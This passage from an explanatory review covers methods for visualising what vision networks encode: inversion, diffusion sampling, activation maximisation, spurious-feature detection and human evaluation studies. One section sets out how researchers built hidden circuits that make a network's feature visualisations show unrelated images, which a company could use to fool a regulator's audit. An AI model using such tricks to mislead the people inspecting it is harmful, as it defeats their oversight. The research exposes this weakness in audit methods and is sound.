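Researchers also fed a decoder feature vectors that did not come from photographs. They drew each number in a vector at random from the values it usually takes, ignoring how the numbers vary together. For the fully connected layers, the resulting images still looked somewhat like real scenes, so a natural-looking image is poor evidence that the features describe anything natural.

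Their HOG reconstructions had a pixel error of 0.24, where 1 is the average distance between two test photographs, compared with 0.61 for HOGgles and 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. The search matched the HOG features far better than HOGgles did, yet its pictures were no closer to the original photographs. Each method does well on the quantity it minimises, so which reconstruction is "better" depends on the measure.

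### Sharp samples from generative models

A generative model can avoid the blur by producing one plausible photograph at a time. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, used a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images and makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. They gave the model a photograph's feature vector as a guide at every step. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same features.

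Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder estimates the mean of p(x | φ), the distribution of images x that have the features φ. The diffusion model draws samples from an approximation to that distribution. Each sample is sharp, but some of its detail comes from the features and some from what the model learned about photographs, and a single sample doesn't show which is which.

Comparing several samples helps show what a feature records. In the two-pixel camera example, suppose the feature value is 2 and the pairs (5, 3) and (9, 7) are equally common in the training images. The generative model then outputs each pair about half the time. Someone who sees only (9, 7) may think the feature records a bright scene, but after ten samples they would clearly see that brightness varies while the difference stays at 2.

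Agreement between samples is harder to interpret. If 99% of the training images with this feature value were (5, 3), nearly every sample would be (5, 3), and the feature would seem to determine brightness even though it doesn't. One way to check is to change the original image and see whether the samples change in the same way, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did with the blue apple.

Bordes and colleagues used both checks on self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph, such as a crop or a greyscale copy. During training, a small network called the projector sits on top of the main network, called the backbone, and the training goal applies to the projector's output. After training, users usually discard the projector and keep the backbone.

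When Bordes and colleagues made a photograph grey, rescaled the object or changed the background colours, the samples from the backbone's features changed to match. This suggests that the features are sensitive to those alterations, contrary to what many people believed. Samples from the projector's output varied much more, and mostly did not reflect whether the photograph was grey. A linear classifier was also about 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate on the backbone's features, which fits the finding that they contain more information.

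The researchers fed the samples back through the encoder and ranked photographs by how close their features were to those of each sample. The original photograph should rank first. Its average rank was 1.00 for DINO (an earlier relative of the DINOv3 encoder), 1.16 for SimCLR (another self-supervised network) and 5.65 for a network trained with labels. The samples are thus less faithful for the network trained with labels, which weakens any comparison between the two kinds of training. Even when the original photograph ranks first, its features may not match the sample's exactly.

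### SigLIP and SigLIP2

Allakhverdov and colleagues got better reconstructions from SigLIP2 than from SigLIP, which may be due to SigLIP2's training. SigLIP learns only to match photographs with their texts, while SigLIP2 also learns to produce captions, fill in hidden parts of an image, and match the output of another version of itself.

The researchers froze each encoder and trained a decoder for it on photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. The decoder has four transformer layers, followed by layers that enlarge the result to full size. It is trained to minimise squared pixel error, so it too tends towards the average image. Before decoding, the researchers scaled the vector for each image patch to length 1, which discards any information the encoder recorded in the lengths.

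To score a reconstruction, they passed it and the original photograph through a separate, larger encoder and measured the cosine similarity of the two outputs, which is 1 when the outputs point in the same direction. They did this once with a CLIP encoder and once with a SigLIP2 encoder.

SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher with both judges. In tests on 1,000 samples at each of four image sizes, from 224 to 512 pixels, every p-value was below 0.01. The weakest result, at 384 pixels with the SigLIP2 judge, had p-values of about 0.00000002 and 0.0002. The differences are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but p-values do not measure how large they are. Larger input images also gave better reconstructions.

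Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute the difference to SigLIP2's extra training tasks. But SigLIP was trained on the English part of a web collection and SigLIP2 on a multilingual part, so the photographs differed too. SigLIP2 also added the new tasks together, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of captioning from that of filling in hidden patches.

The scoring is partly circular because one judge is a larger version of an encoder under test. If SigLIP2 models miss some kind of detail, the SigLIP2 judge will not penalise a reconstruction for getting it wrong. The CLIP judge's agreement reduces this concern, but CLIP was also trained to match images with text and may miss some of the same details.

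The decoder let the researchers test how the encoder stores colour. They took 1,024 photographs, swapped the red and blue channels in each, and computed the features before and after. They looked for one matrix Q that turns every patch's original feature vector into its vector after the swap. They required Q to preserve lengths and angles, and to restore the original vector when applied twice, because swapping red and blue twice restores the photograph.

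If a patch had only two features, its amount of red r and its amount of blue b, Q would turn (r, b) into (b, r). The sum r + b would stay the same and the difference r − b would change sign, so Q would have one eigenvalue of 1 and one of −1. SigLIP2's patches have 768 features, and colour could be mixed among all of them, but a matrix of the same type should still leave some directions unchanged and reverse others.

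The researchers multiplied the features of new photographs by Q and decoded the result. The decoded images had red and blue swapped, and closely resembled reconstructions of photographs whose red and blue values they had swapped before encoding. When they dropped the two requirements and fitted an ordinary linear map, its eigenvalues still lay close to 1 and −1. The decoder had never been trained on swapped features, so the effect probably reflects how the encoder stores colour.

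A similar experiment shows how easily added information can be mistaken for recovered information. The researchers fitted a linear map from the features of greyscale photographs to those of the colour originals. On new greyscale photographs, the map gave plausible colours to skin, grass and sky, and worked best for things with predictable colours. A greyscale photograph of a car does not contain the car's colour, so any colour in the decoded picture is a guess.

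### Recovering images from damaged features

If several feature vectors decode to the same picture, we cannot tell from the picture which vector it came from. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) measured how far a vector can move before the picture changes. They added random noise to the features of 64 ImageNet photographs and, for each photograph, searched for an image whose features matched the noisy ones.

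They avoided pretrained generative models, since a model trained on pictures of dogs might correct a distorted dog using what it learned in training. Instead they used a deep image prior, a network that outputs a picture but has not been trained on any photographs. The search adjusts the network's weights rather than the pixels, and the network's structure favours smooth, natural-looking patterns.

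The amount of damage is 1 minus the correlation between the original and the noisy features. If V is the variance of the features and σ² is the variance of the noise, this distance is approximately

1 − 1/√(1 + σ²/V)

A distance of 0.7 corresponds to noise with about ten times the variance of the features. In the lower layers of VGG19, a convolutional network from 2014, the search still recovered images very close to the originals with that much noise.

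Onoo and colleagues define representation size as the largest distance at which the recovered image stays within a correlation distance of 0.1 of the original. To see how much the deep image prior contributed, they also added noise directly to the pixels and used the prior alone to remove the noise.

| Where the noise was added | Representation size |
|---|---|
| Pixels, with no network | 0.32 |
| VGG19, first convolutional layer | 0.81 |
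| VGG19, start of the third block | 0.73 |
| VGG19, start of the fourth block | 0.40 |
| VGG19, start of the fifth block | 0.11 |

The early layers of VGG19 probably tolerate noise well because they contain many overlapping measurements of the image. If 100 units record the same brightness, each with its own independent noise, averaging them reduces the variance of the noise to a hundredth. This tolerance declines with depth, and by the fifth block the features tolerate less noise than the raw pixels do. For CLIP, the search was unstable and often returned a single flat colour.

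The experiment with damaged features shows a weakness of all these renderings. Two feature vectors can be far apart and still produce the same picture, so identical renderings don't guarantee that a classifier received the same input or would assign the same label.

Onoo and colleagues also found that photographs VGG19 classified correctly had larger representation sizes than those it misclassified, especially in later layers. Each group had only eight photographs, too few to support using the measure to predict errors.

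More broadly, they propose defining what a feature vector represents by what a given procedure can recover from it. They call any such procedure, including inversion, a readout. In their example, someone sees a rope and reports a snake. If the readout is the person's report, the brain activity represents a snake, but another readout of the same activity might recover a rope.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

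CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training brings their outputs for matching pairs close together. To classify a photograph, a user encodes several candidate labels as text and picks the one whose feature vector, or embedding, is closest to the photograph's. In a well-known error, CLIP may choose "iPod" for an apple if someone sticks a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to the fruit.

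Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, returned to this error with the image generator DALL-E 2, which includes a diffusion decoder trained to turn CLIP embeddings back into images. For the labelled apple, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. The decoder still produced apples with high probability and never produced an iPod.

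A probability of 0.02% looks as if the apple had vanished from the embedding, but the way CLIP computes probabilities exaggerates small differences. CLIP multiplies each cosine similarity by a constant s and applies the exponential function, so the ratio of two probabilities is

p(iPod) / p(apple) = exp(s × (c₁ − c₂))

where c₁ and c₂ are the similarities of the embedding to the two labels. Here the ratio is about 5,000, whose natural logarithm is 8.5. If s is 100, a typical value for CLIP, the similarities differ by only 0.085 on a scale from −1 to 1. The embedding could be nearly as close to "Granny Smith" as to "iPod", and the probability would still be almost zero.

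The decoded apples are less conclusive than they first appear. Ramesh and colleagues call these pictures variations, which they generally make by giving the decoder both the embedding and a noise pattern computed from the original photograph. That pattern contains what the embedding left out, and the decoder then adds fresh randomness. If they followed this procedure for the apple, some of its shape could have reached the decoder without passing through the embedding. Starting from entirely random noise would rule this out. Ramesh and colleagues also don't report how many samples showed apples.

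If the apples did come from the embedding, it contained the right information and the error arose in the comparison with the text labels. An engineer who saw only the answer might retrain the encoder to recognise apples, which it could already do. It would take less compute to first train a new classifier on the stored embeddings of objects with misleading labels. If that classifier identified new objects correctly, the encoder would not need retraining.

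Bordes and colleagues give an opposite example. They slightly altered a photograph of a dog to mislead a network trained with labels, and the pictures they then sampled from its features showed a lion. The alteration had changed the features themselves, so the encoder was probably the cause of the error. With self-supervised encoders, the samples still showed dogs until the alteration was large enough for people to see. The faithfulness scores were worse for the network trained with labels, so the lion is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the encoder was at fault.

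A failed reconstruction is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the features may lack the information or the decoder may fail to use it. When Ramesh and colleagues decoded the CLIP embeddings of pictures with two objects of different colours, the decoder often swapped the colours. They suspect that the embedding records which objects and colours are present but not which colour belongs to which object. Training a classifier to tell the embedding of a red cube on a blue one from that of a blue cube on a red one would help test this. Success would show that the embedding contains the arrangement, but after a failure, a more powerful classifier might still find it.

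Even a perfect reconstruction cannot show that a system used the information to reach its answer. Testing this requires changing the information in the features and checking whether the answer changes. For example, Allakhverdov and colleagues' colour matrix could be used to swap red and blue in the features of a ripe tomato, leaving everything else unchanged, to see whether a classifier still labels it "tomato". The same kind of test is needed when a language model receives the encoder's output, since it too can fail to use information that the features contain.

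## Images synthesised to excite one unit, and whether to trust them

Researchers use activation maximisation to find out what a single unit responds to across all photographs, rather than starting from one photograph as inversion does. They hope the resulting feature visualisations will expose units that respond to the wrong thing.

### How the search works

As in inversion, the program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels in many small steps, but now each step raises the unit's activation. If a(x) is that activation for image x, each step is

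x ← x + η(∇a(x) − λ∇R(x))

Here ∇a(x) is the gradient, which lists how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, and η is the step size. R and λ are again the prior's penalty and its weight.

Suppose a unit in the two-pixel camera computes the first pixel minus the second. The gradient is always (1, −1), so from mid-grey, (5, 5), the search brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. Without a prior, it stops at the ends of the brightness range, at (10, 0). With a prior where R is the squared distance from mid-grey and λ is 0.25, it stops at (7, 3). Both pictures correctly show that the unit responds when the first pixel is brighter. The amount of contrast comes from the brightness range or the prior, and neither picture shows that (9, 7) also activates the unit.

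The target can be a single number in a layer, a whole channel, or the network's answer for one category. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got better pictures of a category by maximising its raw score than its probability. The probabilities of all categories add up to 1, so a search can raise the probability of "banana" by lowering the scores of everything else, without producing anything like a banana. They also suggest that probabilities may be harder to optimise.

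### Why the unrestrained search produces noise

In a real network, a search without a prior produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that still excite the unit strongly. Adjusting the step size doesn't help. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns to adversarial images and write that nobody fully understands why they form.

Part of the explanation is the number of pixel values, which is 150,528 in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If nudging any one of them in the right direction raises the activation by 0.001, and these effects add up, then nudging all of them raises it by about 150, though each nudge is too small to see. The right direction can differ from one pixel to the next, so the result looks like noise.

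The network's layout can also produce a checkerboard pattern that occurs in no photograph. Many layers move their filters across the image several pixels at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If the filter's weights are all equal, the gradient for pixels 3 and 5 is twice as large as for their neighbours, and the search brightens them twice as fast. In two dimensions, this uneven brightening produces the checkerboard.

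### Priors, from 2009 to MACO

Erhan and others introduced activation maximisation in 2009, with almost no prior on the image. In a passage that Geirhos and colleagues quote, they suggested that a maximally exciting pattern could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". They doubted that anyone would find such a simple representation for units in higher layers once images became larger.

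Later researchers mostly tried to improve the prior. Some used total variation or blurred the image after every step, which removes real edges along with the noise. In 2015 Google researchers began shifting the image by a few random pixels before each step. In the row of pixels above, a shift of one moves the bright pixels 3 and 5 to positions 4 and 6, where they count only once. The stripes therefore lose their advantage, while a banana excites a banana unit about as much after the shift as before.

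Others searched only among the images a generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures but, as with inversion, some of the detail comes from the generative model.

Olah and colleagues' 2017 method searches for an image by adjusting waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, from broad bands to stripes a pixel or two wide. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its contrast, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. The method scales the waves so that broad shapes form more easily than fine detail. Combined with random shifts, rotations and changes of size, it produced clear pictures for every channel of Inception-V1, a 2014 convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet. Google Research's announcement, also called *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then patterns, then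 parts of objects.

Even a clear picture can suggest the wrong feature. For one unit, the search produced an image with eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then searched for several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. The photographs that activated it supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single picture could have represented it well.

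The 2017 method worked on older networks such as VGG but failed on newer, deeper ones, no matter how many random changes researchers applied. To find out why, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used a vision transformer to generate pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet categories, then averaged the magnitude of each wave across them. The pictures contained far more fine detail than photographs do. The researchers suggest that in deep networks the 2017 method's bias towards broad shapes no longer keeps the noise out.

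Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iθ})

Here r is the list of magnitudes, θ is the list of phases, and F⁻¹ adds up the waves to make an image. The magnitudes are fixed at their averages over ImageNet photographs, so the search can move fine stripes but cannot strengthen them. It can still form objects by changing the phases, because a sharp edge appears wherever many waves rise together, while the same waves with random phases look like cloudy texture. Experiments had also found that people recognise objects mainly from phase.

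Fel and colleagues tested whether the pictures showed the right category by running six other classifiers on them. For pictures made from FlexiViT, a vision transformer, these classifiers assigned the pictures to the intended category 64% to 96% of the time with MACO and 25% to 61% of the time with the 2017 method. MACO's advantage was much smaller on a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where it scored 231 and the 2017 method scored 250 (lower is better).

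MACO also uses random crops and added noise during the search. When Fel and colleagues removed these, the target category's score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the pictures looked less like photographs. The image that excites a unit most therefore differs from the one that people find natural, and the researcher's choice of prior determines which one the search produces.

MACO avoids a generative model, but it still uses the average ImageNet photograph as a prior. A unit that responds to fine, regular stripes may need an image with one strong wave, and MACO cannot make any wave stronger than it is in that average. Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic picture doesn't necessarily explain a network, and that showing a spurious feature may require an image unlike natural photographs.

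### Dumbbells with arms attached

*Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), gives the best-known example of an error exposed by such pictures. In the images they synthesised for the category "dumbbell", each dumbbell was held by a muscular arm. They guessed that the training images had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without an arm.

The post presents the pictures and the guess but does not test the guess on photographs. An arm in the picture means that adding one raised the dumbbell score in that synthetic image. It does not show that the network would miss a dumbbell lying on the floor or mistake an arm alone for a dumbbell. Testing the network on photographs of both would have shown whether it makes these mistakes.

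### Bird feeders labelled as hummingbirds

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all of ImageNet for errors like the dumbbell error and checked their findings on real photographs. They looked for harmful spurious features, which often appear alongside an object and are enough on their own to make a classifier predict that object.

They did not use single units. Near the end of their network, a ResNet-50, each image has 2,048 features, and the score for "hummingbird" is a weighted sum of them. For every hummingbird in the training set, they multiplied each feature by its hummingbird weight. They then used principal component analysis, which finds groups of numbers that rise and fall together. Some hummingbird photographs contain a bird feeder and others don't, so features that respond to feeders tend to end up in one group, or component. The score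 for category k then becomes

score_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

where each α is the contribution of one component to the score.

Each component's picture was made by starting from a plain grey image and searching for a small change that made α as large as possible. Because the network had gone through robust training, this produced recognisable objects rather than the meaningless noise an ordinary network would have produced. For one hummingbird component, the picture showed a feeder and no bird. A feeder was visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and part of one in another 15%.

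A researcher then reviewed ten components for each category, spending 45 seconds per category and about 13 hours in all. A component counted as spurious if its picture mainly showed something other than the named object, the five training photographs with the highest α contained that same thing, and heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. A second person then removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 of the 1,000 categories.

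The feeder was still only a suspicion, like the arm. To confirm it, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the 9 million photographs of the OpenImages collection by α. Of the top 625 that their network called "hummingbird", they kept the 77 that contained no hummingbird but that three ordinary classifiers had also labelled "hummingbird". For "freight car", where the suspected feature was graffiti, they found 179. They used the same procedure to show that the classifiers label eucalyptus plants as koalas.

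Many of the 77 photographs showed red flowers, which also appear in the visualisation. OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, so the researchers added photographs of them from Flickr. In two of the photographs they show, bees are sitting on a feeder. All four classifiers labelled these "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet category.

Because the researchers kept only photographs that the classifiers got wrong, these examples show that the error occurs, but not how often. To measure it more broadly, they assembled 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features and compared them with real examples of the category. For hummingbirds, for example, the score is the chance that a classifier gives a higher hummingbird probability to a photograph of a hummingbird than to a photograph with only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

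| Classifier | Average score | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, the network studied | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 |

The selection makes some classifiers look worse than they are, because it included only photographs that at least two of four chosen classifiers got wrong. The four included the robust ResNet-50 and a smaller ConvNeXt. Even so, classifiers outside this group also scored well below 1. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the training photographs are mainly at fault. The larger dataset has separate categories for some of the objects, including bird feeders, which may be why it helps.

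For the correction in the last column, the researchers set a spurious component's contribution to zero whenever it would raise the score. They did not retrain the network, and the robust ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The improvement is direct evidence that the classifier had been using the feeder and similar features, which no picture could establish by itself.

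Neuhaus and colleagues say that the components and their top training photographs would in principle be enough to find the spurious features without the visualisations. But nearly all of those photographs in the hummingbird category also contain a hummingbird, so they cannot show whether a feeder alone would be enough for the network to predict "hummingbird". A visualisation that starts from grey and ends up showing only a feeder suggests that it would, because the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird. An earlier dataset, Salient ImageNet, was built from training photographs and the five most influential units per category. Its criteria were looser, and it includes more spurious features, 630 in 357 categories, but not the bird feeder.

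### A circuit that fakes the picture

Using a visualisation to guess what a unit detects is safe enough if someone then checks the guess on photographs. An auditor who relies on the visualisation alone takes a larger risk, as Geirhos and colleagues showed by building networks whose visualisations are unrelated to their behaviour.

They started with a unit F in the last layer of Inception-V1 that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They wanted a new unit, A, that would respond to feathers in photographs but produce a doughnut when someone visualised it. The circuit also needs a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Two further units, B and C, act as switches:

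B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. Let k be 100, and suppose an image gives D = 3 and F = 8. If the image is a photograph, E is 1, so B is max(0, 3 − 100) = 0 and C is max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8. A is then 8, the feather response. If the image is synthetic, E is 0, so B is 3 and C is max(0, 8 − 100) = 0. A is then 3, the doughnut response. During activation maximisation the image is always synthetic, so the gradient of A is the gradient of D, and the search produces an image of a doughnut.

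The trick depends on E telling photographs apart from images made by activation maximisation. This is easy because activation maximisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues trained E on about 1.3 million photographs and 472,500 images taken from various stages of activation maximisation. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly.

They then gave every unit in the last layer its own circuit. They could replace each unit's visualisation with another unit's, or the doughnut unit's with a stored image of the Mona Lisa. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, because E occasionally misclassified a photograph as synthetic.

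Synthesised images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues exploited this by adding filters to a layer of ResNet-50 that stay at zero until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. Above that level, the added filters determine what the synthesised image looks like. The images for all 512 units in the layer became nearly identical, but the network's accuracy did not change.

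Robust networks, like the one in the hummingbird study, are only slightly harder to manipulate. Their activations for photographs and synthetic images overlap, so the researchers had to let the added filters affect a few photographs, which lowered accuracy from 63.924% to 63.784%.

Nobody has suggested that the hummingbird network contained such a circuit, which someone has to build deliberately. An auditor who visualised units D and F would still see a doughnut and a feather. People can also learn to detect a particular trick once they know about it. The threat applies to outside inspection, for example when a company wants to hide from a regulator what its model responds to. Other researchers had proposed feature visualisation for such audits, but Geirhos and colleagues conclude that it is not reliable enough.

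### A check on ordinary networks

The fooling circuit sends photographs and synthetic images along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues asked whether something similar happens in an unmodified network.

One test used the last layer of an ordinary Inception-V1, where each unit stands for a known category. If the visualisation for "cat" shows what the network finds in cat photographs, such as paws, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do. The test compared activations layer by layer for ten categories, using rank correlation, which measures whether the units, ranked by activation, come in a similar order for two images.

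The results were scaled so that 1 is the correlation between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the correlation between photographs of different categories. Suppose that in some layer the correlation is 0.5 between two cat photographs, 0.3 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.32 between a cat photograph and a cat visualisation. The visualisation then scores (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.1.

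Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations' similarity scores stayed near 0, meaning that a picture made for "cat" produced activations about as unlike those from cat photographs as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas did. Similarity rose only in the last third. Differences in edges and textures might not matter much, but similarity was also low in layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects.

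A reviewer suggested that any unusual image might fail this check, so Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the scale with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet categories. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar category still produced much more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph of its own category, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result.

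The researchers conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one network and one visualisation method, published in 2017. Their scale divides by how much more alike two cats are than a cat and an aeroplane, so it is unstable in layers where that difference is small. They left out a layer only if the difference was below 0.01. The correlation also covers all the numbers in a layer, most of which may have little effect on the cat score, so a visualisation could match real cats in the few that matter and differ in the rest.

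Passing the check would also prove little. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a training set in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass because it would activate the network much as photographs do, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no improvement to the prior can make activation maximisation reliable for every network, although a better prior might make the visualisations look more like photographs.

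In one theorem about these images, a unit is a function that turns an image into an activation. An ideal visualisation gives the viewer the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both values. The viewer then predicts the activation for a new image. A viewer who always guesses the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that if the viewer knows nothing else about the unit, no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error.

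A one-dimensional case shows why. Let the image be a single brightness x between 0 and 1, and suppose a search has found the lowest activation, 0, at x = 0.2 and the highest, 1, at x = 0.8. At least two units fit:

| Brightness x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit f₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Between the listed points, each unit is either flat or rises in a straight line. Unit f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs, while f₂ has finished climbing by then. Both have the same visualisation. If a viewer guesses the value g at x = 0.5, the error is g for f₁ and 1 − g for f₂, and one of these is at least 0.5. The viewer can't even say whether the activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. (The flat stretches mean that other brightnesses share the extremes, but a tiny tilt would make 0.2 and 0.8 unique without changing the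 argument.)

A neural network can represent either of these very simple units exactly. The result still holds if the viewer knows that the unit's activation never decreases as the image gets brighter. It fails for a straight line in one dimension, where two points determine the line. It can also fail when the viewer knows that the activation changes slowly enough from one image to the next.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but pictures of trained networks may still carry information, since training may rarely produce units like f₁ where a viewer would expect f₂. In some experiments, people who saw visualisations predicted a unit's response better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues consider this consistent with the theorem, because a viewer's way of reading pictures can work for the units in the experiment and fail for others. They add that nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which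 kind a given unit is, and they leave open how typical trained networks behave.

The theorem also applies to real photographs, because two units can respond most strongly to the same ten photographs and differ on the eleventh. Photographs do pass the processing check, since the network processes them as it does any other photograph. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore, not to confirm, and always together with real images.

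A single measurement at x = 0.5 would distinguish f₁ from f₂. The hummingbird study made measurements of this kind. After its visualisation suggested that a feeder would be enough, the researchers ran the classifiers on photographs of feeders. Their conclusion depends on the labels the classifiers gave those photographs, so the theorem does not affect it.

### Pictures for regions of the brain

For most units, nobody knows the right answer to check a visualisation against. Regions of the visual brain are an exception, because neuroscientists have measured for decades what many of them respond to. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied activation maximisation to TRIBE v2, a model of these regions. The model takes features from a video network and predicts a person's brain activity, as a scanner would record it, at about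 20,000 points on the brain's surface.

Bladon and Bent searched for still images that raised the predicted activity in one region while keeping the average elsewhere low. They used no generative model, so a face in the result could not come from a model that had learned to draw faces. For the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, all five searches produced eyes, noses or jaws. For an area that responds to motion, the searches produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. The results for a region that responds to scenes were less clear. They showed parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to call scenes or buildings.

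These pictures evidently carry information about the model, but they are far from typical examples of what the regions respond to:

| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Synthesised image | 0.339 |

The synthesised image drove the predicted face area about four times as strongly as the photograph did. Bladon and Bent call such images adversarial super-stimuli because they produce stronger responses than any natural image does. The filters added to ResNet-50 also relied on this gap between synthetic and natural activations. The factor of four is rough because it comes from a single photograph and depends on where the scale's zero is set. Taking the response to noise as zero gives a factor of about 3.6.

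The images that produced the strongest response were not always the most face-like. In their published grid, Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face pictures with the clearest face their method had ever produced, and they recommend choosing representative pictures by eye. Selecting pictures this way makes the match with neuroscience look somewhat better than an unselected set would. They also knew what each region was supposed to prefer when they described the pictures, and they report no test with viewers who didn't know.

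All the activity in this study is TRIBE v2's prediction. Bladon and Bent did not show the images to anyone in a scanner, so a real face area might respond to them less strongly than to an ordinary photograph of a face.

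## Can people tell from the pictures what a feature responds to?

A researcher who already knows what a unit is supposed to detect will often find it in the picture. A fairer test is to show the picture to people who don't know, ask them a question with a right answer, and count how often they get it right. Viewers of HOGgles renderings had to name an object, but most units don't correspond to a named object, so researchers in Tübingen asked people to predict how a unit would respond.

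### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested channels inside Inception-V1. In each trial, one side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated a unit, and the other side showed nine that activated it least. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the unit's range. Participants picked the one they thought would also strongly activate the unit, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

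Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly 82% of the time when the reference images were feature visualisations made with the 2017 method, 92% of the time when they were ImageNet photographs, and close to chance with no references. They were also more confident with photographs than with visualisations, and about 3.7 seconds faster per correct answer. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to be more helpful than the visualisations.

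A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, who did about as well as the experts. It varied how many reference images people saw. With a single image that strongly excited the feature, accuracy was 64% for a feature visualisation and 73% for a photograph. With all 18 images, accuracy was 72% for visualisations and 91% for photographs. Accuracy was higher with photographs in every arrangement, including the ones that left out the images that excited the feature least.

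Borowski and colleagues defend testing people on photographs because people want explanations of what units do with natural images. This choice may still have given an unfair advantage to the photographs used as explanations. The feature visualisations also excited the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the search at a natural level of activation, the resulting images showed almost nothing meaningful.

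### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

The photographs that most strongly activate a unit that responds to feathers will mostly show birds, so a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. Supporters of feature visualisation argued that a synthesised image contains only what causes the response. If so, the image should help people predict which part of a photograph the unit depends on.

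Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different place. In one copy, the square covered the place where this reduced the activation most, and in the other, the place where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more. The study involved 323 crowd workers, including 50 in each of its five main conditions.

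People who saw feature visualisations were right 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the important patch scored 66% to 67%. People who saw no reference images scored 60%.

The 60% is above chance because people can make a sensible guess without knowing anything about the unit. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object uncovered is right 63% of the time, and so is choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer area. With the pictures, people therefore did about four percentage points better than a rule that ignores the unit. The two first authors also took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers.

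A square of fixed size is imprecise, since it may hide several candidate causes at once or only part of the right one. But everyone saw the same squares, and synthesised images still gave no advantage over photographs on the task that was expected to suit synthesised images.

### Larger models were no easier to read

Both experiments used the same network from 2014. There were reasons to hope that newer models would be easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so each might have to represent fewer things. Models trained on more data had also begun to make more human-like decisions.

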